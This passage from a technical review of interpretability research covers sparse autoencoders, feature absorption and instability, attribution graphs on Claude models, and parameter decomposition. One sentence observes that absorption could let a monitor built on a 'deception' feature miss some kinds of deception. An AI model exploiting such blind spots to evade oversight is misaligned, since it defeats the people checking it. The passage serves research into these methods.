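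Whether the effects of features add up depends on the computation that follows them. In the one-layer model they nearly do, because the neurons' output goes almost directly into the scores for the next word. In Claude 3 Sonnet, half of the layers come after the features. In a few examples, Templeton and colleagues compared the effect of ablating each feature with an estimate that assumes the effect is proportional to the feature's activation, and found a correlation of 0.8. Because that comparison covers only single features, it doesn't test for interactions between them.

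### Failures of training

Even if a network has a definite set of features and every feature is a direction, the autoencoder may fail to find them.

The most obvious sign is reconstruction error. When Bricken and colleagues replaced their model's neuron activations with a reconstruction from 4,096 features, the layer kept 79% of its contribution to predicting text. With 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%. Results in larger models were worse. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Gao and colleagues (2024) inserted an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstruction failed to account for up to 35% of the variance of the activations.

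One reply is that the autoencoders are too small. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest autoencoder. Larger autoencoders had features for rarer concepts. The researchers estimated that an autoencoder would need about a billion working features to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion word fragments. A billion features in total might not be enough, because some never become active. These made up 2% of the features in the smallest autoencoder and 65% in the largest.

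More features also reduce the error by letting the autoencoder memorize its training data. In the extreme case, it could have one feature for every training vector, which would reconstruct the data perfectly and explain nothing. Some of the error also has structure, since Engels and colleagues (2024) could predict much of its size and direction from the original activations with a simple linear formula. Sharkey and colleagues take this as a sign that autoencoders may systematically miss something. Better training might recover it, but it might also be something that a short sum of directions can't express.

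The penalty causes errors of its own because it shrinks feature values. Suppose a feature with a direction of length 1 has a true value of 1. The autoencoder minimizes (1 − f)² + λf, and the best value of *f* is 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, *f* is 0.9. Many later autoencoders avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *K* largest numbers in the code, a rule called TopK. But then a researcher has to choose *K*, and nobody knows the correct value for a language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test on artificial data with 128 known features, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of the features when *K* was 20 and 23.4% when it was 50.

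The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its training data. According to Sharkey and colleagues, autoencoders trained on general text usually lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on conversations had one.

### The word "short"

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a failure that is harder to detect because the features involved look convincing. They studied Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, using autoencoders Google had published for it. They asked the model for the first letter of various words, a task where every correct answer is known.

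Chanin and colleagues found a feature in one autoencoder that seemed to mean "starts with S". It responded to most such words but not to "short", although the model could spell that word. Another feature, which responded only to "short" in its various spellings, was active instead. Ablating the second feature strongly reduced the model's tendency to answer "S", but ablating it had no significant effect once they had removed its small component along the "starts with S" direction. They used the term "absorption" for this pattern, in which a more specific feature represents part of what the general feature would be expected to represent.

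This happens because of how the loss is calculated. If "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles, representing a word that has both properties with two features adds 2λ to the loss. A single feature along their sum adds 1.41λ and reconstructs the activations equally well. Training therefore favors learning the combined direction and switching off "starts with S" whenever the word is short.

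Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only alongside another, absorption appeared in that pair but not in the other two features. They then found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders. Their measure counted only cases in which the general feature did not activate at all and one other feature clearly dominated, so it probably underestimates how often absorption occurs.

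Absorption is the clearest case of a training failure because the correct features existed in the artificial data, but a different solution had a lower loss. Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity would not be enough to fix it. Later researchers changed the design instead. For example, *Tree SAE* (2026) arranges features in a hierarchy, so that general and specific features no longer compete on equal terms, and uses the first-letter task as a test.

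Absorption also means that an inactive feature is not reliable evidence that its concept is absent. For example, a researcher who uses a "deception" feature to monitor a model could miss the kinds of deception for which the autoencoder has learned a more specific feature.

### Features that are not single directions

Sparse autoencoders are designed to find features that each lie along one direction and vary in strength. Engels and colleagues (2024) found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, which need two dimensions. Sharkey and colleagues treat the assumption that every feature is one-dimensional as refuted. That leaves a weaker form of linearity, in which features add together and grow with the strength of the concept but may have more than one dimension.

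An autoencoder can represent a circle only piece by piece. With 12 evenly spaced directions, only one active at a time, the squared error for a point midway between two directions is 6.7% of the point's squared length. With 24 directions it is 1.7%, and with 48 it is 0.4%. The error keeps falling as directions are added, so a researcher can't tell from the loss when the list of directions is complete. The researcher might give each of the 48 directions a plausible label and still not notice the circle, which two coordinates would describe exactly.

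Here the autoencoder uses the wrong kind of part, and better training would only repeat the mistake in finer detail. The proposed repair is to change the parts again. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) replaces single directions with subspaces, which are planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and tests the result for absorption. Other researchers model curved shapes, usually called manifolds. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examines what these shapes imply for training ever larger autoencoders.

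It is unclear how much of a language model consists of such shapes. Few concepts form natural cycles as days and months do, so circles may be rare. But quantities that vary continuously, such as a person's age or a position in a line of text, could cause the same difficulty without forming a circle.

### No fixed list of features

Larger autoencoders tend to divide a feature of a smaller one into several, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. Their autoencoder with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The one with 4,096 features had three. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third, which at first puzzled the researchers, to base64 that encodes readable text. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature became two in the next larger autoencoder and eleven in the largest.

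Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an autoencoder of unlimited size would find an ideal set of features and that smaller ones summarize this set more coarsely, so they did not regard splitting as a defect. The base64 example supports this view, because the third feature captured a real distinction that nobody had thought to look for. But they also noticed that features sometimes merged from one autoencoder size to the next, so features at different sizes do not form a simple tree.

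The conjecture faces a further problem if the more specific features are compounds. Bussmann and colleagues (2024) trained a second autoencoder on the directions learned by a first. It broke an "Einstein" feature down into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E", among others. Larger autoencoders may therefore be adding combinations of features instead of discovering more basic ones. Leask and colleagues (2025) concluded that autoencoder features are not canonical units, meaning that no single size of autoencoder gives the correct features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) summarize the result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by saying that the features change with the size of the autoencoder and can be merged across sizes.

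Templeton and colleagues' larger autoencoders also had features with no counterpart in the smallest, such as a group for earthquakes, so increasing the size does add new content. But neither the loss nor the interpretability ratings determine what size to stop at.

Even autoencoders of the same size can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features of each pair and counted two matched features as the same if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder weights and the decoder directions, where 1 means an identical direction and 0 a right angle. The autoencoders shared 42% of their roughly 32,000 features on Pythia-160M and 30% of their 131,000 features on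 Llama 3 8B.

Even among nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a given autoencoder appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features were hard to interpret, but some were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Any single run therefore misses features that a researcher would find meaningful.

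Some of this variation comes from training choices. Longer training increased the overlap, and autoencoders with the penalty described above were more stable than TopK ones. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used the penalty and fewer features, had found that more than 90% of features were shared. Adding features reduced the overlap, although one would expect it to rise if larger autoencoders were approaching an ideal set. Paulo and Belrose recommend viewing the features as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as the list that the model "truly" uses.

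In the most detailed reply, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the model was different and features needed only similar decoder directions to count as a match. Most features were either stable, reappearing in nearly every run, or unstable, reappearing in almost none. Removing a number of stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features responded more often to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

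They also found that the unstable features of different runs lay in roughly the same subspace, so each run may represent the same region of the activations with different axes. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, by their measure, the unstable features occupied around 60% of the available dimensions, and any two subspaces of that size must overlap. Their experiment with artificial data is more convincing. When they confined the known features to a few dimensions, the autoencoders recovered the subspace but not the individual features.

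The dependence on starting weights has two possible explanations. The network may have definite features that the autoencoder can't pick out, as in the artificial data, or there may be several equally good ways to divide the same activity. If a concept occupies a plane, for instance, no pair of axes within it is more correct than another, so we should expect different runs to find different pairs. In that case, the plane is a better candidate for a part than either axis.

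### Random networks and simple probes

Heap and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, and automatic descriptions of the resulting features were still plausible. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the features' overall scores were similar to those for trained models in several settings. A good average score is therefore poor evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

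Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control two years earlier and come to a more favorable conclusion. They shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained an autoencoder on it. Many of the features responded to a single word, and they could not make sense of most of the others. The two results are compatible if automatic scoring rewards features that are easy to describe. A random network's activations still contain information about the input word, so a feature for one word can score well even if the network has learned nothing. In Paulo and Belrose's trained model, for example, a feature for percent signs scored 0.95.

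The random-network control doesn't refute the better-supported features, such as the Arabic feature, because there is no reason to expect a random network to use that feature to predict Arabic text. But it does show that researchers need to test a feature's effect on the output, or at least repeat the scoring on a random network, before treating its description as a discovery about the model.

Comparing autoencoder features with probes tests whether the features are useful. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labeled examples to read one property from the activations. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes recognized harmful requests better than classifiers built on autoencoder features, especially for kinds of request missing from the training examples. Similarly, Chanin and colleagues found that no published autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B had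 first-letter features as accurate as a probe. After its comparison, DeepMind's team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Other comparisons have been more mixed, partly because they used different baselines. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe positive results for autoencoder classifiers compared with a probe that uses only the last position in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that much of this apparent advantage disappeared when probes could combine information from all positions. But they also found one feature that classified sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical more accurately than the official labels of a standard test.

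A probe can only detect a property that someone has thought of and labeled, so it could not have found the third base64 feature. Autoencoders can therefore still be useful for exploration even when probes outperform them. Their worse performance is a more serious problem for the claim that they recover the network's own units. If the model has a feature for harmful requests, a good list of its features should include it, and reading that feature should work about as well as training a probe. But a probe's success does not show that the model uses the direction the probe found, so the comparison doesn't show which method is closer to the mechanism.

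### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies and found that no single verdict fits them all. They separate four claims: that an autoencoder recovers a known structure, that people can interpret its features, that the features take part in the model's own computation, and that they are useful for a task. Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the others.

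Simpler methods still compete well with sparse autoencoders for controlling a model. In one benchmark, researchers tried to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. One method took the difference between average activations for different languages and added it to the model's activations. It scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the same idea applied to autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods worked in different layers, so the autoencoder alone may not explain the whole gap.

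Some researchers have responded to these failures by keeping directions as the parts and trying to make training more reliable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs and built a new autoencoder from the most stable ones. It reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders can behave alike without having learned the same features, so stability still needs its own test. Other researchers have replaced single directions with subspaces, hierarchies or curved shapes. Many simply use the features as a convenient vocabulary.

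Hu and colleagues call the features "underdetermined" as mechanisms, because the same activity can be decomposed in more than one way. Even a complete and stable list of features would not show how the network computes them. Sharkey and colleagues point out that an autoencoder describes the activations that enter and leave a network's mechanisms, while the mechanisms themselves are in the weights.

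## Attribution graphs: how the new parts work together

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) took a first step from listing features to explaining how a model reaches its answer, by using autoencoder features as the parts of a circuit. Its main task was subject-verb agreement in two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For example, the model should prefer "does" to "do" after "The athlete that the managers like", even though the plural "managers" is closer to the verb.

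They compared pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and estimated each feature's effect on the choice of verb:

estimated effect = slope × (activation in one sentence − activation in the other)

The slope is how fast the model's preference between the two verbs changes as the feature's activation changes. One backward calculation gives the slopes for many features at once, so the researchers did not have to replace features one at a time. They estimated the effects of links between features in a similar way and kept the features and links whose estimated effects exceeded a threshold.

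A circuit of 100 feature nodes accounted for most of Pythia's performance on new sentences, and one of 500 accounted for most of Gemma's. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half. This comparison overstates the features' advantage, because some nodes in the feature circuits each stand for everything that an autoencoder failed to reconstruct at one place in the model. Removing such nodes from the running vector severely damaged performance. Marks and colleagues also tested only the later two-thirds of each circuit, because early features respond to particular words that the new sentences did not share.

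Both models used two routes. In one, features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. In the other, features that detect the boundaries of the inserted clause help carry this information past "managers" to the verb's position. But the circuits that revealed these routes, which were small enough to read by hand (86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma), accounted for only 21% of performance.

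### Replacing the layers of neurons

In these circuits, layers of neurons still stand between the features, and a link sums up whatever those neurons compute. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore replaced the neurons too. Their tool, the transcoder, resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from its input instead of rewriting a single set of activations. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads the running vector at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones:

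aᵢ = JumpReLU(eᵢ · x)

ŷ(L) = Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ(L)

Here *x* is the running vector at the feature's own layer, and *eᵢ* contains the feature's learned weights. JumpReLU sets numbers below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. The direction *dᵢ(L)* is what feature *i* adds at layer *L*, and the sum covers all features from layers up to *L*. Training brings ŷ(L) close to the neurons' real output in every layer and penalizes active features.

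A replacement model is the original model with these features in place of its neurons. With 10 million features, the replacement for an 18-layer research model had the same most likely next word as the original in 50% of test cases. The researchers left out words that the original got wrong or predicted with high confidence, so the rate on ordinary text may be higher. But the replacement is still a poor stand-in for the original, given how often the two differ on harder words.

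Ameisen and colleagues dealt with this by building a corrected version for each input. They added the transcoder's mistakes back as constants, called error nodes. They also fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much each head takes from each position, at their values in the original run, and did the same for the number by which the model divides its running vector to adjust for length. The corrected version always gives the same output as the original on that input. This agreement is not evidence for the features, because useless features would only make the error nodes larger.

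### From a replacement model to a graph

With these quantities fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

link from s to t = aₛ × w(s→t)

The weight *w* is constant for that input and includes the fixed attention patterns along the way. If feature *s* has an activation of 4 and the weight is 0.5, it contributes 2 to feature *t*. The contributions from all earlier features, input words and error nodes add up exactly to the number compared with feature *t*'s threshold. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions, from the words of the input to the model's answer.

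Even a short input can produce millions of links. An automatic procedure removes the nodes and links with the least influence on the answer, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behavior explained by about 20%. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues group similar features by hand. In a graph for completing an acronym, for instance, three features respond to "digital" in different contexts. All three matter only because the word begins with D, so they form one group. The researchers also tried automatic grouping, but no method could produce all the groups they needed.

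Researchers who make the groups by hand can read into them what they hope to find. Ablation or another intervention in the original model can reveal a bad grouping, provided the researchers choose the groups before they see the results.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) followed that order in applying the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might first identify Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorized a connection between Dallas and Austin.

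According to the graph, the model reaches "Austin" both through Texas and directly from Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features raise the score of "Austin" both directly and through features for saying "Austin". Some links also run straight from the Dallas features to "Austin".

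Lindsey and colleagues then inhibited each group in the original model by setting its features to negative multiples of their normal values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the features for "capital" weakened the ones for naming a capital and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers inhibited the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

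For a more specific test, they took the California features from a second prompt, which asked about the state containing Oakland. They then inhibited the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento".

This is strong evidence for the intermediate step. If the model had only memorized that Dallas goes with Austin, we would not expect California features to make it produce California's capital. The word "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so the two-step route also outweighed the direct link from Dallas to Austin at the strength used. The experiment is weaker evidence of how the model normally balances the two routes, because the researchers set the strengths. Some other swaps needed stronger activation, mainly when the substituted place was not a US state.

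Some confirmed predictions are stronger evidence than others. Ameisen and colleagues point out that their intervention method almost guarantees the predicted effect on features directly linked to the altered one, so the informative results are the effects further along the chain. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's answer.

### Two routes to 95

When the same model adds 36 and 59, one group of features computes the last digit from the 6 and the 9, while another estimates that the sum is near 92. The model combines the two results to get 95.

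Each route includes features that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Some intermediate step is necessary because a feature that compares a weighted sum with a threshold cannot recognize a total, such as 5, in one step. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because both pairs of problems contain the same four numbers and so give the same combined input.

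Inhibiting the last-digit features of either number suppressed the last-digit route and left the estimate mostly intact. Inhibiting the approximate features did the reverse. This is a double dissociation like those in neuropsychology. The evidence for separate routes is stronger here because the researchers had also traced the links within each route. But some details do not fit. When the 6 was inhibited, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, inhibiting the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

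Lindsey and colleagues found that their graphs usually contain parallel routes, though only some are as independent as these. Where the routes are this independent, the model is closer to being nearly decomposable than its dense connections would suggest.

### How often the graphs help

The published examples are successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs explained only a small part of what the model was doing.

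Error nodes are one obstacle, because nothing in the graph explains where they come from. In a graph that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative of their research model, 61% of the influence on the answer traced back to the words of the input, and the rest came from error nodes. Another prompt used scrambled spelling and capitals to disguise a request to write malware. Almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused.

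The features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active for all of them. Grouping related features by hand works around this in a single graph but makes it hard to tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism.

The most serious gap in attribution graphs is that they don't show why attention heads attend to particular parts of the prompt. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph correctly links the first "Sally" to the answer, but this explains almost nothing without the reason the heads attended to that word. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was right.

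### Explaining where the heads look

A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap. If the two positions that a head compares are both sums of features, its score is also a sum, with one term for each pair:

score = Σᵢⱼ qᵢkⱼwᵢⱼ

Here *qᵢ* is the activation of feature *i* at the current position, *kⱼ* is the activation of feature *j* at the position being compared with it, and *wᵢⱼ* depends on the head's weights. The full formula also has terms for constants and reconstruction errors. Each term here is a product, so neither feature contributes to it alone. If both activations are 1 and the weight is 4, removing either feature or both lowers the score by 4. The interaction is therefore 4 − 4 − 4 = −4.

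For "Aunt Sally", the heads that retrieve the name respond partly to a match between the two positions, which both have features for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed these features from the relevant heads' input at the first "Sally", the model predicted generic names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attend to the option with 1945 because it has "correct answer" features. Error nodes still hid most of the computation that produces those features.

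An attribution graph with fixed attention leaves out how the input changes which heads attend to a token. For example, when asked whether a banana is yellow, the model answers "Yes", and when asked whether it is red, it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues expected to find a step that recalls the banana's color and compares it with the one in the question, but they found that broadly similar banana features contributed to both answers through different heads. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the color is right, and another when it is wrong. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in the input to these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The color therefore affects the answer by changing which heads attend to "banana".

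Compensation also reappeared in the "Aunt Sally" experiment. The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. They suspect that later heads start attending to the name when earlier ones stop, as in the hydra effect, but they did not investigate further.

To include attention and track which head carries which link, Kamath and colleagues went back to sparse autoencoders, so the links through layers of neurons were no longer linear. They warn that such links may be hard to interpret or may hold only for the input being studied.

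Other researchers have studied the same problem without attribution graphs. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the few dimensions through which one position attracts attention from another. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides the space in which heads compare positions into interpretable parts, then measures how much of an attention score each part explains and how much remains unexplained. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, present an interactive tool for investigating more broadly what attention heads do.

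### Replications and other choices of parts

In 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reviewed the early replications with researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. In Gemma-2-2B, a prompt about the state containing Dallas again produced a graph with a Texas step and a shortcut. By then people had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, a website for studying the insides of models. In 2026 Neuronpedia began to offer graphs that trace attention.

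A replication in GPT-2 gave less tidy results. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to continue with a number above 11. Some features promoted larger numbers only when the first year was close to 11, while others did so regardless of the year. One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. An earlier study of the same ability gave a somewhat different account. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* takes the results as validation of the method, but also as a hint that sparse models may divide a mechanism differently.

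Addition raises a similar doubt. Other researchers found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, whereas the attribution graphs show lookup tables. According to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure into many separate features, much as autoencoders do with circles. The lookup features may therefore partly reflect how the transcoder represents the computation. The interventions on last digits are good evidence that the model handles last digits and approximate size separately, but weaker evidence that it uses a table to do so.

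Even the move to learned features may not have been necessary. *Circuit Tracing* reports that transcoder features clearly outperform neurons on its measures of interpretability and completeness. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated one of the case studies from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* using ordinary neurons and obtained analogous results. One case study can't settle the question, but if the result holds more widely, researchers could have moved from listing parts to describing their organization without first replacing neurons with features.

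### How much of the form comes from the method

An attribution graph has the form of complex localization, with linear links between the parts. Its sequences are more complicated than Wernicke's because they branch, rejoin and skip steps, but a researcher can state the task of each feature in the Dallas graph without describing the rest of the graph.

Some of this form comes from the model, whose layers run in sequence. The Texas step and the separability of the two routes for addition are also real findings, because the method did not require them. The linear links and the lack of mutual dependence are weaker evidence about the model, because the method removes several places where a part's contribution could depend on the others.

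| Choice in the method | What it can hide |
|---|---|
| Attention patterns stay fixed | Features that change where heads look, and heads that take over from others |
| The divisor for the vector's length stays fixed | Rescaling that restores part of a lost contribution |
| Only active features appear | Backups on standby and features that others suppress |
| Features can write to many later layers | Successive layers that reinforce one another |
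| Each graph covers one input | Parts whose role changes with the context |

Suppose an attention head takes 80% of its mixture from word A and 20% from word B because a feature at A increases its attention to A. Without that feature, the head might take 80% from B, quadrupling B's contribution. The graph keeps B's share at 20% because it holds attention fixed. Interventions won't reveal this difference if researchers hold attention fixed in those tests too, as Ameisen and colleagues did.

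Attribution graphs show only active features, which is a known limitation when suppressed features help explain a model's output. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default in conversations. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them, and this helps explain why the model answers at all. The graph omits these suppressed features, but Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin.

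Attribution graphs can also omit mutual reinforcement between features. Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders with single-layer ones on a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for the country that goes with Copenhagen. The single-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoders merged the repeated features, which made the graph shorter and easier to read but removed the reinforcement. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, their graph misrepresents it. Such reinforcement would be one of the better candidates for an integrated system in a language model, but cross-layer transcoders, the preferred tool, can't show it.

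An attribution graph describes one input at a time, which makes the functions assigned to features look more settled than they are. When the model completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, the features for 4 + 5 push it toward saying "9" and also supply the 9 for the multiplication. Other features, which respond to the kind of expression, favor using the 9 in the multiplication. A researcher who saw only a graph for 4 + 5 would have concluded that the features for 4 + 5 produce the answer 9.

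Something similar happens when the model writes verse. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" are active on the line break, before the model writes the second line. These features promote "rabbit" at the end of that line and "like" earlier in it, which prepares for the comparison with a rabbit. Lindsey and colleagues needed a separate graph for each word to see both effects. They found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined.

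Ameisen and colleagues tested how far the fixed, linear description holds by perturbing features in both the corrected replacement model and the original, with attention frozen, and comparing the effects. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over more layers, especially in the size of the effects. Because attention was frozen in both models, it can't have caused these differences, so the description is also incomplete in what it does cover. The evidence supports it better for short stretches of a graph than for long chains.

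These graphs are best classified as complex localizations of single responses. The Dallas interventions support the steps and their order. But if a graph shows no compensation or mutual correction, that isn't evidence that the model lacks them. The "Aunt Sally" experiment suggests that some compensation returns once attention is free to change.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object that a transcoder computes a different kind of function from the layers it imitates, a problem that including attention would not solve. Even an accurate graph is therefore hard to relate to the weights that do the computing, and gives little guidance on how to edit those weights or how the model will behave on other kinds of input.

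## Parameter decomposition: parts found in the weights

A transcoder is much wider than the layer it replaces and often uses a different activation function, so it can compute things that the layer could not. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that to choose a replacement that works the way the network does, researchers would already need a fairly clear idea of the form of the network's computation, which is what they are trying to discover.

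*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a layer that only multiplies its input by a fixed table of weights. The table itself is the shortest description of this layer, but a transcoder with enough features can sort the inputs ever more finely and describe the table as thousands of special cases. The paper therefore proposes dividing the weights instead of the activations. Unlike features, which are properties of the input, the parts found this way are steps in the network's computation.

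### Dividing the weights

The method treats all the weights of a network as one long list, θ, and looks for components of the same length that add up to it:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Any list of numbers can be divided in endless ways, so Braun and colleagues set three requirements:

1. **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the original weights.
2. **Minimality:** on any one input, a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output.
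3. **Simplicity:** each component involves as few layers, and as few directions within them, as possible.

A decomposition that treats every neuron as a component would be perfectly faithful to the network, which is the first requirement, but the description would be long and its parts polysemantic. Treating the whole network as one component would also be faithful, but it wouldn't explain anything about how the network works.

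Braun and colleagues tried the method on the toy model that stores five features in two neurons, arranged as a pentagon. They reasoned that the right components are five tables, each holding one feature's column of weights and zeros elsewhere. When only one feature is active, its component gives the same output as the full table, because the bias and the ReLU remove the overlap with neighboring features. Standard ways of factoring a table could find at most two components, because the table has only two rows.

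Attribution-based parameter decomposition uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters on an input. It then keeps the *k* most important components and trains them to reproduce the network's output. It found the five columns with almost exactly the right directions, though about 11% too short. But the method needed extensive tuning, researchers had to choose *k* in advance, and each component took up as much memory as the whole network.

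### Removing parts in every combination

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the cost by dividing each table of weights *W* into much smaller pieces, called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Subcomponent *c* measures how much of direction *v_c* the input *x* contains and outputs direction *u_c* scaled by that amount. A table of weights can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Researchers can later group subcomponents that work together into larger components.

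They also replaced the slopes with ablation. A small additional network predicts the importance *g* of each subcomponent on each input, from 0 to 1. During training, the subcomponent's strength is multiplied by

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from nothing to full. Training keeps the output close to the original and penalizes high importance, so a subcomponent should count as important only if the network needs it.

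The random numbers matter because parts can cancel each other. Suppose A adds 5 points to a score and B subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a method that removed all the apparently unneeded parts at once could discard the pair. Random removal will sometimes weaken only one of them, which changes the output, so both have to count as important. Training therefore takes interactions between parts into account, while most other methods check for them later.

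The method handles backups less well. If either of two parts can do a job, marking one as important is enough, and the penalty favors leaving out the other. A decomposition of GPT-2 small could therefore omit its backup heads on ordinary inputs.

On the pentagon, the new method recovered the directions perfectly and the lengths to within about 1%. It also succeeded on a version with an extra layer, where the earlier method had failed. These are good tests because the right answer is fairly clear.

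The correct answer was less clear for the network that Braun and colleagues had trained to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. They had divided its output weights into about 100 components, one for each function, but the new method found a single component covering all the output weights. Bushnaq and colleagues were at first unsure which answer was correct, then concluded that the earlier one resulted from a bad choice of *k*. They may well be right, since the new decomposition matches the network's weights more closely. But they settled on the correct answer partly by using the method under test, so this success is weaker evidence for the method than the pentagon result.

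### A whole language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents across its 24 weight matrices, and training used about 10,000 of them. On average, 205 subcomponents, or about 2% of those used, were important at any one position in a text.

They made two main changes to the method. They searched for the most damaging combination of removals during training, because they had found that random removals could miss combinations that made the model's predictions worse than random guessing. They also added a penalty that encourages a subcomponent with two unrelated uses to split.

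The table shows how well the model predicts text when different subcomponents remain. The last column gives the share of the original training computation the model had used when it reached the same loss.

| What remains | Loss | Share of training computation |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important subcomponents, with the others randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
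| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

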